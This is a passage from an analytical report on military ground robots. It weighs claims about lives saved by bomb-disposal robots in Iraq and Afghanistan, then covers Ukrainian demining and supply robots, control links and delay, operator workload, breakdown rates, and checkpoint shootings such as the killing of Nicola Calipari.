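The maker's mission count is also doubtful. Bob Quinn, who ran the TALON business, told Macmillan in March 2010 that "our robots" had been on 112,000 missions. Six months later the Pentagon's total for all makes of robot was just over 125,000. TALONs are unlikely to have done nearly nine tenths of those missions, because PackBots were about as numerous. Quinn may have been quoting a total for all robots.

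### The claim that robots disarmed three quarters of the bombs

Quinn also told Macmillan that robots disarmed "roughly 75 percent" of IEDs. That can't mean 75% of all the bombs insurgents laid, because troops were finding only about half of them, according to Lieutenant General Oates of the counter-IED agency. If Quinn meant 75% of the bombs that troops found, robots disarmed fewer than four in ten of all those laid. That would still be many bombs, but the only source for the figure is a company that was selling the robots.

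Macmillan reports that the counter-IED agency recorded 1,448 incidents in Afghanistan in the first two months of 2010. Troops disabled 817 of those bombs, or 56%, and the rest injured 313 coalition troops and caused 60 deaths. The 817 include bombs disabled by any method, so the figure doesn't show how much robots contributed.

The 56% is also a share of known bombs only. According to *Pentagon Report Shows Huge Jump in IED Attacks in Afghanistan* (2010), a bomb counted as an incident if troops found it or it went off, and the agency acknowledged that a significant number of others might have remained undetected in the ground.

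### Did robots save many lives?

Bogosh made the most modest claim, telling AFCEA that "well over 100 people" were alive because teams had been able to use robots, though he said the exact number was hard to calculate. His workshop received robots damaged by explosions every day, and he had seen some blown to pieces by blasts that would have killed a person. In 2008, a QinetiQ North America executive credited the TALON with helping to save "thousands" of technicians and engineers from injury or possible death. The Pentagon article *The Increasing Role of Robots in National Security* credited robots with saving thousands of lives.

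Estimating how many lives robots saved from the number of missions or bombs requires knowing what would have happened without a robot. Clearing a bomb protects the people who would have passed it, but a team without a robot might have cleared the same bomb by hand, blown it up or closed the road. The robot's contribution is mainly that a technician did not have to stand beside the bomb. It may also have let teams clear more bombs in a day, and those extra clearances would be part of its contribution too.

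These benefits are easy to mix up in the Afghan figures. The 631 bombs that troops did not disable caused 60 deaths, or about one for every ten or eleven bombs. At that rate, the 817 disabled bombs would have caused about 78 deaths in two months. Even if that estimate is right, the credit for preventing those deaths goes to everyone who found and disabled the bombs, including sharp-eyed soldiers and dog handlers. The estimate may be wrong, because the bombs that troops found could have been the badly hidden or badly made ones.

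How many technicians robots saved depends on how dangerous the walk to a bomb would have been. If each of the 125,000 robot missions replaced one walk, and one walk in 1,000 would have killed the technician, robots saved about 125 lives. At one death in 10,000 walks, they saved 12 or 13. Robots could have saved 2,000 technicians only if about one walk in 62 would have been fatal, or an even higher share if many of the missions involved no bomb. No army would have kept sending people forward with that death rate, and it would have blown up more bombs in place or used other roads instead.

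So Bogosh's estimate is believable, although he gave it during the war and without a method. "Thousands" is hard to believe as a count of technicians who would otherwise have died. It is more plausible if it includes injuries, or the soldiers and civilians who would later have driven past the bombs, but then only part of the credit belongs to the robot.

Another way to count is by wrecked robots. Skinner (2015), in *AUVSI 2015*, reports the US Army's manager for ground robots as saying that combat had destroyed some 800 of them and damaged thousands that went back to work. The manager counted each one as a soldier who had not been killed or injured. This is better evidence than a mission count because something dangerous did happen to the robot. But teams took risks with robots that they would not have taken with people, and they sacrificed some on purpose. By the manager's count, Gordon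 saved several soldiers, but a team whose technician had just been blown up at a junction would hardly have sent another across the road to keep looking.

Claims about blast damage vary as well. In 2008 QinetiQ North America said a TALON could be repaired more than ten times, on average, before it needed replacing. Five years later the company claimed that TALONs in Iraq had been blown up an average of 13 times each. Even if only 1,000 TALONs had served there, that would mean 13,000 explosions. In 2006 the Joint Project Office counted 150 robots destroyed and 16,000 robot repairs of every kind a year.

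Casualty trends can't settle the question either. *Effective Bomb Attacks Decline in Afghanistan* (Pellerin, 2011) reports Oates's figure that the share of bomb attacks that were effective fell from 25% to 16% between August 2010 and January 2011. Robots had been in Afghanistan for eight years by then, so their arrival does not explain this drop. *House Questions Joint IED Success Claims* (2008) reports that congressional investigators had already warned against this kind of inference. Better surveillance, better tactics and more tips from local people could all have lowered casualties, and the investigators found it impossible to show which of the counter-IED agency's programmes worked, or how well.

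Later audits found the same problem. GAO (2010) found that the agency had no reliable way to measure the effectiveness of its efforts, although Inside Defense reported that GAO accepted that measuring their overall effect was difficult. In 2016 the Pentagon's inspector general examined 95 counter-IED projects and found that the agency had decided the future of eight of them, which had cost $112.5 million, without proper assessments. Military Times' *Effectiveness of some counter-IED efforts unproved, Pentagon report finds* (2016) adds that the Army had disbanded the team that collected reports in the war zone on how well such equipment worked.

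These audits covered counter-IED spending in general, so they don't show that robots failed, but they help explain why there is no good estimate of the lives robots saved in a decade of war. To make one, an army would have to record, for every suspected bomb, whether a person or a robot approached it, why, how long the task took and who got hurt. It could then compare the results for similar bombs. It should also record the teams' procedures, which in Northern Ireland may have mattered more than the robot.

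### The robots that came next

The US Army had bought more than 7,000 robots by the time it planned its three standard types. According to Aylward, the medium one, the Man-Transportable Robotic System Increment II, weighs 74 kg and was to replace the TALON. Endeavor Robotics won a $100 million contract, with an option for $58 million more, and the Army expected production to begin in fiscal 2019.

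The small type was to weigh no more than 11 kg, so that a soldier could carry it in a pack and change its tools in the field. The heavy type could weigh up to about 450 kg, because dealing with a car bomb requires a strong arm and a stable base. In 2019 the Army chose QinetiQ to build the small robot and FLIR, which had bought Endeavor, to build the heavy one.

The government owns the technical standard that all three types were to follow, so the Army should not have to depend on one company for upgrades. But a design fault in one model affects a much larger part of a standard fleet than of a mixed one.

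Britain replaced its ageing Wheelbarrows with a heavy robot too. In 2017 the Ministry of Defence ordered 56 T7s from the American company Harris, now L3Harris, for £55 million. The T7's hand controller pushes back when the gripper meets resistance, so the operator can feel some of what the arm is doing. That should help with the problem of judging distance on a screen, but better handling in a demonstration doesn't show that a team will clear more bombs or lose fewer technicians.

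### Clearing mines in Ukraine

Ukraine has to search about 460,000 hectares of land for mines and unexploded munitions. Much of that work is searching fields metre by metre, whereas a disposal team in Iraq usually drove its robot to one suspicious object.

In 2026 Ukraine's Defence Ministry approved a robot called NEO-1 for military use. According to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has 460,000 hectares of mined land*, the 60 kg machine drags a metal detector over the ground while the mine-clearers stay outside the danger area. It can drive itself or take commands from an operator up to 500 metres away, or up to 3 km away with an extended link. A charge lasts up to eight hours. The same chassis can carry 70 kg of supplies or tow a 120 kg cart, so a unit short of transport may be tempted to use the robot for deliveries instead.

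NEO-1's detector is supposed to pick up mines that contain very little metal while ignoring shell fragments and bits of wire. These aims conflict, and handheld metal detectors missed nearly all the plastic items in the Oklahoma trials. NEO-1's detector may do better, but a buyer should ask for a test on low-metal mines in ground full of fragments, with both misses and false alarms reported.

The robot's top speed of 7 km/h is a poor guide to how fast it can clear land. If it searched a strip one metre wide at 1 km/h without stopping, it would cover 0.8 hectares in an eight-hour day, and a thousand such robots would need about 575 days to search all 460,000 hectares once. In practice they would stop at every signal, and a person or machine would still have to deal with each mine.

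Ukraine also uses much heavier machines with an operator on board. Euromaidan Press' *40-tonne machine and fleet of robots* describes the ScanJack 3500, which weighs nearly 40 tonnes and is driven from an armoured cab. It clears mines to a depth of 30 or 40 cm at no more than 1.5 km/h. It suits open fields but not the inside of a ruined house, where rubble hides tripwires and booby traps. Ukrainian teams want small robots to search for explosives and destroy them in such buildings.

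Colonel Oleh Shuvarskyi said the equipment shown alongside the ScanJack reflected the field experience of demining units. However, the published figures for NEO-1 cover its weight, speed, range and load, not how much land it has cleared or how many mines it has found or missed. Ukraine planned to order more than 25,000 ground robots in the first half of 2026, but that number includes robots of all kinds, most visibly for supply and combat, so it doesn't measure results in mine clearance either.

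## Keeping the robot working and the operator informed

A ground robot is of little use if the control link drops, the operator can't see well enough, or it breaks down. Jorge Rivero, a retired US Marine bomb-disposal technician, had the first two problems in Afghanistan in 2013. In Modern War Institute's *Networked for War*, he describes spending nearly 40 minutes driving a TALON down a shallow ravine towards a suspected bomb. None of the robot's four cameras clearly showed what its tracks were about to hit, so he stopped every few metres and switched between views to work out what was around it. The rest of his team and its guards waited in the open.

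On other missions the link between the robot and its operator failed, especially when a building or ditch separated them. The team leader then had to walk up to the bomb and disarm it by hand. Lost links caused more of the team's mission failures than any other problem.

### Radio, cable, satellite and mesh

Hills, walls and trees obstruct radio signals sent close to the ground. In *SpaceX Starlink internet isn't fast enough for Ukraine's combat robots*, a Ukrainian developer named Burukin tells Pultarova that ground-to-ground radio reaches only a couple of kilometres. His team extends the range to more than 40 km by using a tethered drone to lift a repeater 150 metres into the air. Jamming can still break the link, and Rivero says Ukrainian operators suffer interference from their own side's transmissions as well as from Russian jammers.

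Radio jamming doesn't affect a fibre-optic cable, but Korshak reports in *Your Questions About UGVs, a.k.a Ground Robots* that the Ukrainian battalion he visited rejected fibre because it catches on too many things. CEPA's *Mechanical Medics Transform Ukraine's Frontline* reports that a company of Ukraine's 92nd Assault Brigade still uses it on some terrain.

An operator can control a robot over a satellite link from almost any distance. Ukraine relies mainly on Starlink, the American company SpaceX's satellite network. So many terminals share it near the front that a robot may get as little as 10 megabits per second, which degrades the video. Pultarova reports that the poor video limits robots to about 10 km/h, so they need up to two hours to cross a contested zone 20 km wide. Better video might not make them much faster, because Korshak gives the same top speed but attributes it to the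 difficulty of driving over bad ground.

Ukrainian soldiers disagree about how well Starlink withstands jamming. Those Korshak met said jamming it was impractical. Eugene, the company commander in the 92nd, told CEPA that heavy jamming can cut the link completely, because a terminal needs GPS to locate itself and connect to the satellites. Trees also interfere with the link. He once helped another unit guide a robot carrying a wounded soldier over 1.7 km, and the link dropped every five metres. The trip took two and a half hours, and he thought 95 out of 100 such missions would fail. Both accounts may be right for their own part of the front, so a buyer should ask where a link worked as well as how often.

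Starlink can also fail everywhere at once. Protz (2025) reports in *Starlink back online overnight* that an internal software fault took it down for about two and a half hours in July 2025. Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, said crews carried out combat missions without video, according to The Standard's *Ukraine says Starlink's global outage hit its military communications*. Army Recognition's *Starlink disruption exposes limits of Ukrainian battlefield reliance on U.S. private company* describes another outage, which he reported along the whole front that September. Russian troops later lost access to the network altogether. They reportedly had to steer their robots from nearby with handheld consoles, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia's ground drones lost Starlink*. Working that close exposes the operators the robots are supposed to protect.

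In a mesh network, each robot, drone or ground station can relay signals for the others. If one relay fails, the signal can take another path, provided another relay is close enough. Eugene's company gets a range of about 7 km this way, or 30 km when a small aircraft carries a transmitter. It sometimes sends one robot ahead only as a relay, and its supply robot can switch automatically among 16 connections. Ryan O'Leary, who commanded a volunteer unit in Ukraine, told Asia Times that mesh networking is "essentially a prerequisite" for using ground robots at scale. But the relays need power and someone to place them, and the enemy can destroy them.

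| Link | Range reported from Ukraine | Delay | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct radio | A couple of kilometres (Pultarova) | Low | Terrain, buildings, jamming |
| Radio with an airborne repeater | Over 40 km (Pultarova) | Slightly higher | Jamming, loss of the repeater |
| Mesh | About 7 km, or 30 km with an aircraft (CEPA) | Grows with each relay | Jamming, gaps between relays |
| Fibre-optic cable | Length of the cable | Very low | Snags and breaks |
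| Starlink | Wherever the service works | Varies with the network | Trees, weather, vibration, GPS jamming, outages |

### What the robot does when the link drops

Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, says a robot that loses its control channel either stops or becomes uncontrolled (Euromaidan Press' *Problem with Ukraine's 25,000 combat robots isn't hardware*). If the robot has its own navigation software, its crew can decide beforehand whether it should then stop, return or carry on.

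A robot that stops won't run anybody over, but it may block a road, and the enemy can destroy or capture it, so somebody has to fetch it. Eugene's company welded a hook to one of its robots, which it calls Mr. Hook, and uses it to drag stalled robots back.

A robot that loses its link to the operator can sometimes be saved by retracing its route to the last place where the link worked. To do this, it must know where it is, and Russian jamming often blocks GPS. Carrying on may suit a supply run along a familiar road, but it is a poor choice for a robot on its way to a bomb, because the operator can no longer halt it if somebody enters the danger area.

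The crew also has to decide how long the robot should wait before doing any of this. If the link dropped every five metres on Eugene's 1.7 km trip, it dropped about 340 times, and a robot that headed for home each time would have made little progress. It would do better to stop during a brief loss of signal and turn back only after a longer one.

The choice is harder with an armed robot. If it stops, it leaves a weapon where a passer-by or an enemy could reach it. If it returns, it may drive a loaded gun towards its own troops while nobody is watching through its cameras. If it carries on, it may arrive among people who weren't there when the operator planned the route. Uncommanded movement is also far more dangerous when the robot is armed.

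Engineers can set the gun's response to a lost link separately from the wheels' response, so that the gun locks as soon as the link drops and stays locked until an operator has a live picture and deliberately unlocks it. Before the robot leaves, a commander should know both settings and have seen the crew test them by cutting the link on a range.

### How much delay an operator can cope with

Even a working link delivers the picture late. *A Neural Network Based Teleoperation for Remote Controlled Vehicles* (2026) reports measured delays of about 100 milliseconds for commands to reach a one-tenth-scale vehicle over a real network and 300 milliseconds in the other direction. At 10 km/h, a robot covers about 1.1 metres in the combined 400 milliseconds.

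The equipment also adds delay. *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025) reports that the network and steering together could take up to 750 milliseconds to carry out a command. The paper describes its test vehicle as safe only below 20 km/h. At that speed, the vehicle would travel about four metres during the delay.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses*, had ten volunteers steer a simulated robot along a route with the commands delayed by up to 500 milliseconds. As the delay grew, the volunteers slowed down and strayed further from the route. Both speed and accuracy first dropped significantly between 200 and 300 milliseconds. Brain activity changed earlier, between 100 and 200 milliseconds, which suggests that the volunteers were working harder before their driving got noticeably worse.

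The researchers suggest 400 milliseconds as the maximum allowable delay, partly because they found no significant difference in speed between 400 and 500 milliseconds. But the experiment had only ten participants, so it could easily have missed a real difference. The participants also didn't have to drive around a bomb or under fire.

Spotting targets may be less sensitive to delay than driving. *Human-robot interaction in the context of simulated route reconnaissance missions* (Chen, Durlach and colleagues, 2008) describes an earlier simulation of route reconnaissance that added a 250-millisecond delay between the operator's command and the robot's response. The delay made no significant difference to the number of targets operators detected. But operators who had only a teleoperated robot detected the fewest targets, probably because driving took so much of their attention.

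### What the camera leaves out

A narrow camera angle hides obstacles beside the robot, while a very wide one distorts the scene and makes distant objects look smaller. In a US Army driving experiment with three lenses, people drove faster and more accurately with the middle angle on five of the course's six parts. Seeing the vehicle's front edge also helps the operator, but Rivero couldn't see it.

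Tyczka, Wright and colleagues wrote in *Study of high-definition and stereoscopic head-aimed vision for improved teleoperation* (2012) that nearly all disposal robots then in use had single-lens, standard-definition cameras. Operators had to judge distances from shadows and similar clues. They could also locate an object by touching it with the arm, but this risked setting off the bomb.

Letting the operator aim the camera by turning their head may help with driving. In *Effects of Locomotion and Viewpoint Control on Immersive Robot Telepresence for Navigation* (2026), participants who did this hit the walls less often, and for less time, than those who aimed the camera with a joystick. The advantage was clearest when participants drove with a joystick. But the type of control made no significant difference to how well they completed the search for targets. An army that wants a robot for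 reconnaissance should therefore test searching separately from driving.

### Two jobs, or eight robots

An army may want a soldier who already has a job, such as a vehicle's gunner, to operate the robot as well. Joyner, Chen and McCauley-Bell (2006), in *Robotic Control In A Multi-Task Environment*, tested this combination with a simulated, partly autonomous robot. Operators detected 80% of targets through the robot when that was their only task, and 68% when they also had to work as gunners. When doing both jobs, they detected 52% of human targets.

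Gunnery also gets worse. *Effectiveness of Concurrent Performance of Military and Robotics Tasks*, from the US Army Research Laboratory, describes a later simulation in which people became worse at protecting their own vehicle as the robot task got harder. It also reviews research on software that alerts the operator to possible targets. Operators tend to stop acting on alerts that are often false, and they have to keep checking for themselves if the software misses many targets. Software that was less than about 70% reliable was worse than none.

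Giving one person more robots doesn't necessarily help them find more targets. *RoboLeader* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2010) reports a US Army experiment in which 30 people each searched a simulated town for ten armed insurgents and ten IEDs, once with four robots and once with eight. The robots followed planned routes, and the operator had to spot the targets in their video.

| Average result | Four robots | Eight robots |
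|---|---|---|
| Insurgents found, out of 10 | 6.8 | 5.3 |
| IEDs found, out of 10 | 8.4 | 7.1 |
| Workload score (higher means harder) | 64 | 69 |

With twice as many robots, people found nearly a fifth fewer targets. They also knew less about where their robots were and what they had searched. Half of the participants had software that suggested new routes when a road was blocked. It saved them about three minutes on missions that otherwise took almost 24, but it didn't significantly improve their detection of targets. Participants with the software enlarged the robots' video less often, and the researchers suspected complacency. In the 2008 route-reconnaissance simulation, people who had three vehicles found no more targets than those with a single semi-autonomous one, and were less likely to finish on time.

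The number of robots can also change during a mission, as some break down and others join. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, showed 34 people seven-second clips of between 4 and 24 simulated drones and asked which colour of drone had disappeared. Small changes in number from one clip to the next had little effect on accuracy, but people did worse after a jump of eight. After a small reduction, they tended to rate the work as harder than people who had been watching the smaller number all along did. The clips were too short to show how someone would perform after hours on watch, but the results suggest that a commander who gives an operator several more robots at once should expect mistakes.

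In the field, one robot usually needs several people. Eugene's company uses a driver and a navigator for a single supply robot. Even the team that tested a robot swarm for DARPA had five roles, according to *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023). One person planned the mission and another gave the swarm its instructions, while others looked after the robots' condition and the work in the field. Korshak guessed that the battalion he visited had 200 to 250 people to run and maintain dozens of robots. Its commander had more robots than he could staff. A buyer who budgets only for the driver will badly underestimate the cost.

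### Attachment to the robot

Operators sometimes treat their robots as more than equipment. For *The Quiet Professional*, Carpenter (2013) interviewed 23 US military bomb-disposal personnel individually about the robots they used every day, asking each the same core questions and following up on their answers. Some gave their robots names and genders and said they felt angry when one was destroyed, according to PBS NewsHour's *Empathy for military robots could affect outcomes on the battlefield* (2013).

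They also understood that the robot was a tool. In a later book, Carpenter lists the reasons they gave for talking about it as if it were alive, including boredom, loneliness, humour and the habits of a small team. How long they had worked with a particular robot mattered too.

A commander might worry that an operator will hesitate to risk a favourite robot and put a person in danger instead. The personnel told Carpenter that attachment didn't affect their work (University of Washington's *Emotional attachment to robots could affect outcome on battlefield*). This is useful evidence of how they saw themselves, but people may not notice such an influence or want to admit to it. The team in Iraq that named its TALON Gordon still sent it back to work after two bombs and a gunfight.

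Interviews like these can reveal feelings and motives that nobody had thought to look for, but twenty-three of them can't establish how common the attachment is or whether it ever changed a decision. To find out, an army would have to compare how readily operators risk familiar and unfamiliar robots on similar tasks.

### How often robots break down

The best-known studies of breakdowns are more than twenty years old. *Analysis of How Mobile Robots Fail in the Field* (Carlson, 2004) gathered 44 examples of failure from 13 studies of robots for urban combat and for searching collapsed buildings. The robots ran for an average of 6 to 20 hours before failing, depending on what counted as a failure. The control system and the parts that move the robot or handle objects failed most often. Many designs had been tested in too narrow a set of conditions, and radio range in towns was already a common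 problem.

People caused some of the failures, more often by making a slip in the right action than by choosing the wrong one. In two of the studies, crews could have repaired two thirds of the failures in the field. But in another, 94% of failures stopped the task until someone repaired them.

*How UGVs physically fail in the field* (Carlson and Murphy, 2005) draws on ten studies and 15 robot models, including robots that searched the ruins of the World Trade Center. One study followed 13 robots in regular use for two years. They averaged about eight hours between failures and were fit for use less than half the time.

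A robot that averages eight hours between failures can still fail during a much shorter task. If the risk of failure is the same in every minute, the chance of finishing a task without one is e^(−t/m), where t is the length of the task and m is the average time between failures. For a two-hour task and an eight-hour average, that is e^(−0.25), or about 78%.

| Average time between failures | 2-hour task | 8-hour task | 24-hour task |
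|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 78% | 37% | 5% |
| 24 hours | 92% | 72% | 37% |

A robot that is good enough for most bomb calls may therefore be far too unreliable for sentry duty. A spare helps a lot on short tasks. If two robots each have a 78% chance of finishing the task, at least one should finish about 95% of the time, provided the same mud or heat doesn't stop both.

Failures aren't purely random, because parts wear out and rough ground breaks them sooner. *Towards a Predictive Model of Mobile Robot Reliability*, a Carnegie Mellon University report, proposes adjusting the failure rate for operating conditions. A buyer could do this in a simple way by asking for separate average failure rates on roads, in mud and in winter.

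### Losses and repairs in Ukraine

No comparable study of the robots now in Ukraine is public, and armies at war have reasons to keep their losses secret. Small Wars Journal's *The Robot Medics of Ukraine's Frontline* (2025) reports that one unit lost two robots in 60 missions, one through operator error and one to a drone. That is a loss rate of about 3% per mission, but with so few missions the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 11%. Ukraine's Defence Ministry counted more than 9,000 ground-robot missions in March 2026, according to UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine Builds Its Ground Robots for the Kill Zone*. At a 3% loss rate, Ukraine would have lost about 300 robots that month.

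Other accounts of losses differ widely. The battalion Korshak visited didn't lose a robot every week, though he noted that it was well supported and careful about where it sent them. Yuliia Trybushna of the robot maker NUMO Robotics told Asia Times that it was "better to lose four machines than one soldier". Several robots may be lost before one brings a wounded soldier back. According to Rivero, Russian drones destroy most of the Ukrainian robots that are lost, so even a mechanically reliable robot may not last long.

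Ukraine also publishes a count of Russian ground robots destroyed, which began at 1,306 (Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine just added a new line to its Russian-losses ledger*). The count is Ukraine's own claim about Russian losses, and a loss rate cannot be calculated from it without the number of Russian missions.

How quickly a damaged robot returns to work depends on where the mechanics are. Rivero writes that American disposal teams routinely sent broken TALONs and PackBots back to their makers in Massachusetts, although the military had its own repair facility. Ukrainian brigades put workshops of ten to twelve people inside their drone battalions, and these workshops can often fix a robot within hours. The workshops also make replacement parts and change radio frequencies when Russian jamming changes. Eugene's company spends about a week adapting each new robot for the front.

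The variety of models makes this work harder. Ukraine has around 270 makers and 550 models, according to Ihor Shmyryov of the state defence-technology agency Brave1, although Trybushna says that only 20 to 25 companies produce at scale. In The Strategist's *Better to use (and lose) robots than soldiers* (2026), Ivan Halenko, a Ukrainian officer, complained of "different nuts and bolts, different motors, different power connectors". When parts don't fit other models, a workshop can't easily strip one wrecked robot to repair another, and it has to stock many more spares.

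The US Army had the same trouble with the robots it rushed to Iraq, but Ukraine also benefits from the variety. Trybushna points out that some ground suits tracks and some suits wheels, and her company can produce a new version that fixes soldiers' complaints within days. Shmyryov says Russia backs only one or two designs and adapts more slowly. Ukraine could keep much of that advantage by standardising batteries, connectors and controls while letting makers compete on the rest. Common controls might also shorten operator training, which can take a few months that some brigades can't spare.

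## Using robots at a checkpoint

A team dealing with a roadside bomb can usually take its time, but soldiers at a checkpoint may have only seconds to decide whether the driver of an approaching car is a bomber or is just confused. In March 2006 Lieutenant General Pete Chiarelli, the second most senior US general in Iraq, described a gunner near Fallujah who had fired on a car the week before that turned out to be full of explosives. Chiarelli thought many people would have died if the gunner had waited, but he told the story while explaining why he wanted soldiers to fire on fewer cars. By then, according to Stars and Stripes' *US seeks to reduce civilian deaths at Iraq checkpoints* (2006), US soldiers had killed or injured many hundreds of Iraqi civilians who had driven too close to a checkpoint or convoy without realising it.

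The soldiers were supposed to follow escalation-of-force procedures, a series of steps for dealing with someone who may be a threat, from signs and warnings up to lethal fire. These procedures work within the rules of engagement, a military force's own orders on when and how its members may use force. In Iraq, soldiers would signal and shout, then fire warning shots, then shoot to disable the car or kill the driver. Chiarelli pointed out that most young soldiers couldn't shout in Arabic, that a warning shot could ricochet and kill someone, and that shots at an engine could miss.

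### How many civilians soldiers shot

The US military didn't count these incidents reliably before 2006. In eight weeks early that year, it recorded more than 600, including cases where nobody fired. A civilian died in about 5% of them and was injured in 11%. More than 70% happened in daylight, so darkness explains only a minority of them.

According to military figures reported by Macdonald (2006) for Reuters, seven civilians a week were killed in 2005, four a week in January 2006 and one a week by June, after orders to improve checkpoint procedures. The January rate fits the eight-week count. The 2005 rate is less certain because the records were poor, although the military also reported 350 deaths in about 4,000 incidents that year, according to Democracy Now!'s *350 Iraqi Civilians Killed at US Checkpoints in '05* (2006).

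The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Hundreds of civilians gunned down at checkpoints* (2011) used leaked US war logs to count 832 deaths at checkpoints and around convoys. Of the dead, 681 were civilians, including at least 30 children, and 120 were insurgents. Truthout's *Iraq hundreds of civilians gunned down at checkpoints* reports 13,963 incidents from 2004 to 2009. Together, these figures give about one civilian death for every 20 incidents, close to the military's own rate for early 2006.

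The two sets of records differ for particular years. For 2005 the logs show nearly 300 civilian deaths, fewer than the military's 350. For the year to mid-2007 they show 567 civilians killed or wounded, more than the Army's 429, according to Islamweb's *Iraq files reveal checkpoint deaths*. Both sets probably omit some shootings.

Nearly six civilians died for every insurgent, but that ratio doesn't measure how often a gunner was right to suspect a bomb. Some of the insurgents may have had guns rather than bombs, and the count of people shot leaves out bombers who got through. The figures also combine checkpoints with convoys, and a robot at a checkpoint can't help a driver who comes up behind a convoy.

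### The shooting of Nicola Calipari

On the evening of 4 March 2005, US soldiers at a roadblock near Baghdad airport fired on a Toyota Corolla carrying Giuliana Sgrena, an Italian journalist whom militants had just released, and two Italian agents. The soldiers killed Nicola Calipari, the agent who had negotiated her release, and wounded Sgrena and the driver. American and Italian investigators couldn't agree on a joint report, so each government published its own. Arie compares the two reports in *Dueling views of the Sgrena shooting*.

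According to the US report, the gunners first saw the car about 140 metres away and thought it was going faster than 80 km/h. It kept coming despite a light signal and warning shots. The Washington Times (2005) reported that the Italian driver put his speed at 40 to 56 km/h when the shooting began. A car covers 140 metres in just over six seconds at 80 km/h, and in 9 to 12.5 seconds at the speeds the driver gave.

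No signs or lights marked the approach, because the unit's warning signs were in storage. The soldiers had judged that three concrete barriers across half the road were enough. They had already turned back 15 to 30 vehicles that evening, none of which got more than a few metres past the line where the soldiers signalled to drivers. The Italian driver said the light and the gunfire came only seconds apart. That could be true even if the American account is correct, because the whole approach would have lasted about six seconds.

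The soldiers also had reason to be nervous. Insurgents had attacked that spot 13 times in four months. A roadblock there normally lasted 10 to 15 minutes, but this one had been in place for over an hour to protect the US ambassador's convoy. The unit had asked to lift it and been refused. Nobody had told the soldiers that the ambassador had reached the airport by 8:10, well before the shooting.

The US report cleared the soldiers who shot the Italian agent, noting that they had been fully briefed and had carried out more than 1,000 traffic checks. The Italian report, released on 2 May, concluded that the killing was unintentional but blamed stress and inexperience, according to JURIST's *Report on shooting of Italian agent* (2005).

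Neither side could prove how fast the car was going. Troops had moved the vehicles without marking their positions. CBS News' *Italy Chides U.S. Soldiers* quotes the Italian investigators as saying this made it impossible to establish the speed, the stopping distance or the path of the bullets. A robot's camera at the roadblock could have settled much of the argument if the army had kept the recording. But the warning signs in storage, which cost far less than a robot, might have prevented the shooting.

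### What a robot can do at each step

Troops used robots at checkpoints in Iraq and Afghanistan, mostly to inspect vehicles. Other uses are technically possible, but public accounts of those wars contain little or nothing about them.

| Step | Reported in Iraq or Afghanistan | Proposed, tested or possible in principle |
|---|---|---|
| Signal and warn | Soldiers' own lights, signs and shots | A robot with lights and a loudspeaker up the road |
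| Look under the car | ODIS, PackBot, Spector | An inspection robot that finds and searches parked cars by itself |
| Look into the car | PackBot, some with an explosives sensor | A camera on a tall mast, controlled from 450 metres |
| Question the driver | Soldiers and interpreters in person | An interpreter speaking through the robot |
| Block the road | Concrete barriers, spike mats | A heavy robot as a movable barrier |
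| Fire | Remote-controlled gun turrets | A mobile robot that fires on a car |

A robot could do the most to prevent mistaken shootings by signalling to drivers. In 2006 Colonel Brian Jones, a brigade commander, wanted his soldiers to put signs, cones and spike mats well ahead of their vehicles, and Chiarelli's staff were testing lasers to catch drivers' attention. Soldiers can use these tools without a robot, but a robot could add a recorded warning in Arabic and a closer view of the car. Chiarelli wanted gunners to count the people in a car, since few if any suicide car bombers had carried a passenger, and a camera up the road could make counting easier in daylight.

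The Omni-Directional Inspection System (ODIS), a flat, 20 kg robot from Utah State University, slides under a car and films its underside. Moore, Flann and colleagues describe the original plan, which was for ODIS to travel through a car park, work out which spaces were occupied and sweep under each vehicle. The version used in war was remote-controlled. In February 2004, two US Army engineers took ten of these robots to Iraq and Afghanistan, six of which went to Baghdad's Green Zone.

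ODIS replaced a mirror on a stick, which a soldier had to hold right beside the car. An operator could use the robot from up to 100 metres away, according to Beasley in *Six Utah State robots helped out with Super Bowl security*. Bill Smuda, an Army research engineer, said in DVIDS's *Robots put distance between troops, danger* that it could also see things a mirror missed. *TARDEC Robots Provide Safer, High-Tech Inspection Capabilities At Border Crossings* records that the Army later had a second under-vehicle robot, Spector, built for both wars. None of these accounts gives the share of hidden bombs the robots found.

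**Looking inside** a vehicle requires a longer reach. The PackBot could stand up on its tracks to raise its arm another 30 cm, high enough to see into a truck's cab or a car's boot. ODIS had a retractable mast, and after a demonstration in 2005, John Parmentola, who directed Army research management, thought of using such a mast to hold Fido, a sensor that detects explosive vapour. His team chose the PackBot to carry it and had a prototype ready 90 days after receiving the money. Aylward reports that four went to Iraq for trials and that the counter-IED agency then ordered 120. Parmentola said soldiers found it easy to use and effective, but he gave no rates for missed bombs or false alarms.

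All these inspection robots work only once a car has stopped, but soldiers in Iraq shot at drivers because they hadn't stopped. The robots protect the soldier who would otherwise open the boot, but not a family that misses the signal to stop 100 metres earlier.

Inspection also takes time. If a robot needs four minutes per car, it can check 15 an hour. At a crossing that receives 60 cars an hour, the queue would grow by 45 cars every hour and become a target itself. A commander would therefore have to reserve the robot for selected cars, or buy several.

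Questioning through a loudspeaker could let one interpreter serve several checkpoints, but it would not remove misunderstandings. After the Calipari shooting, a US soldier spoke to the Italian driver in Spanish, the only language they shared, and understood him to say that he had heard shots, panicked and sped up. The Italian report suggested that the soldier had misunderstood.

A 76 kg TALON is too light to stop a car, so concrete and spike mats remain the better choice for blocking the road at a fixed post. A heavy robot might be useful where a unit has to block a road for ten minutes and then move on, as the soldiers near the airport expected to do.

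Remote-controlled guns had reached Iraq by the end of 2004, when *Armed Drones Rolling to Iraq* mentioned pictures of South Korean troops using machine-gun turrets there. The same article reported that the US planned to send SWORDS robots, an armed version of the TALON, which the Army also considered using as sentries.

### A time budget for one car

A car at 50 km/h covers 100 metres in 7.2 seconds. Suppose a remote operator needs 1.5 seconds to notice that the car isn't slowing and another second to switch on a warning. The control link adds a total of 0.4 seconds, about what the test on a small vehicle measured. The driver then takes two seconds to see the warning, understand it and brake.

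That takes 4.9 seconds, which leaves the car 32 metres from the barrier. An alert driver who brakes firmly stops in another 19 metres, about 13 metres short of the barrier. If the driver takes one second longer to react, the car hits the barrier even with firm braking.

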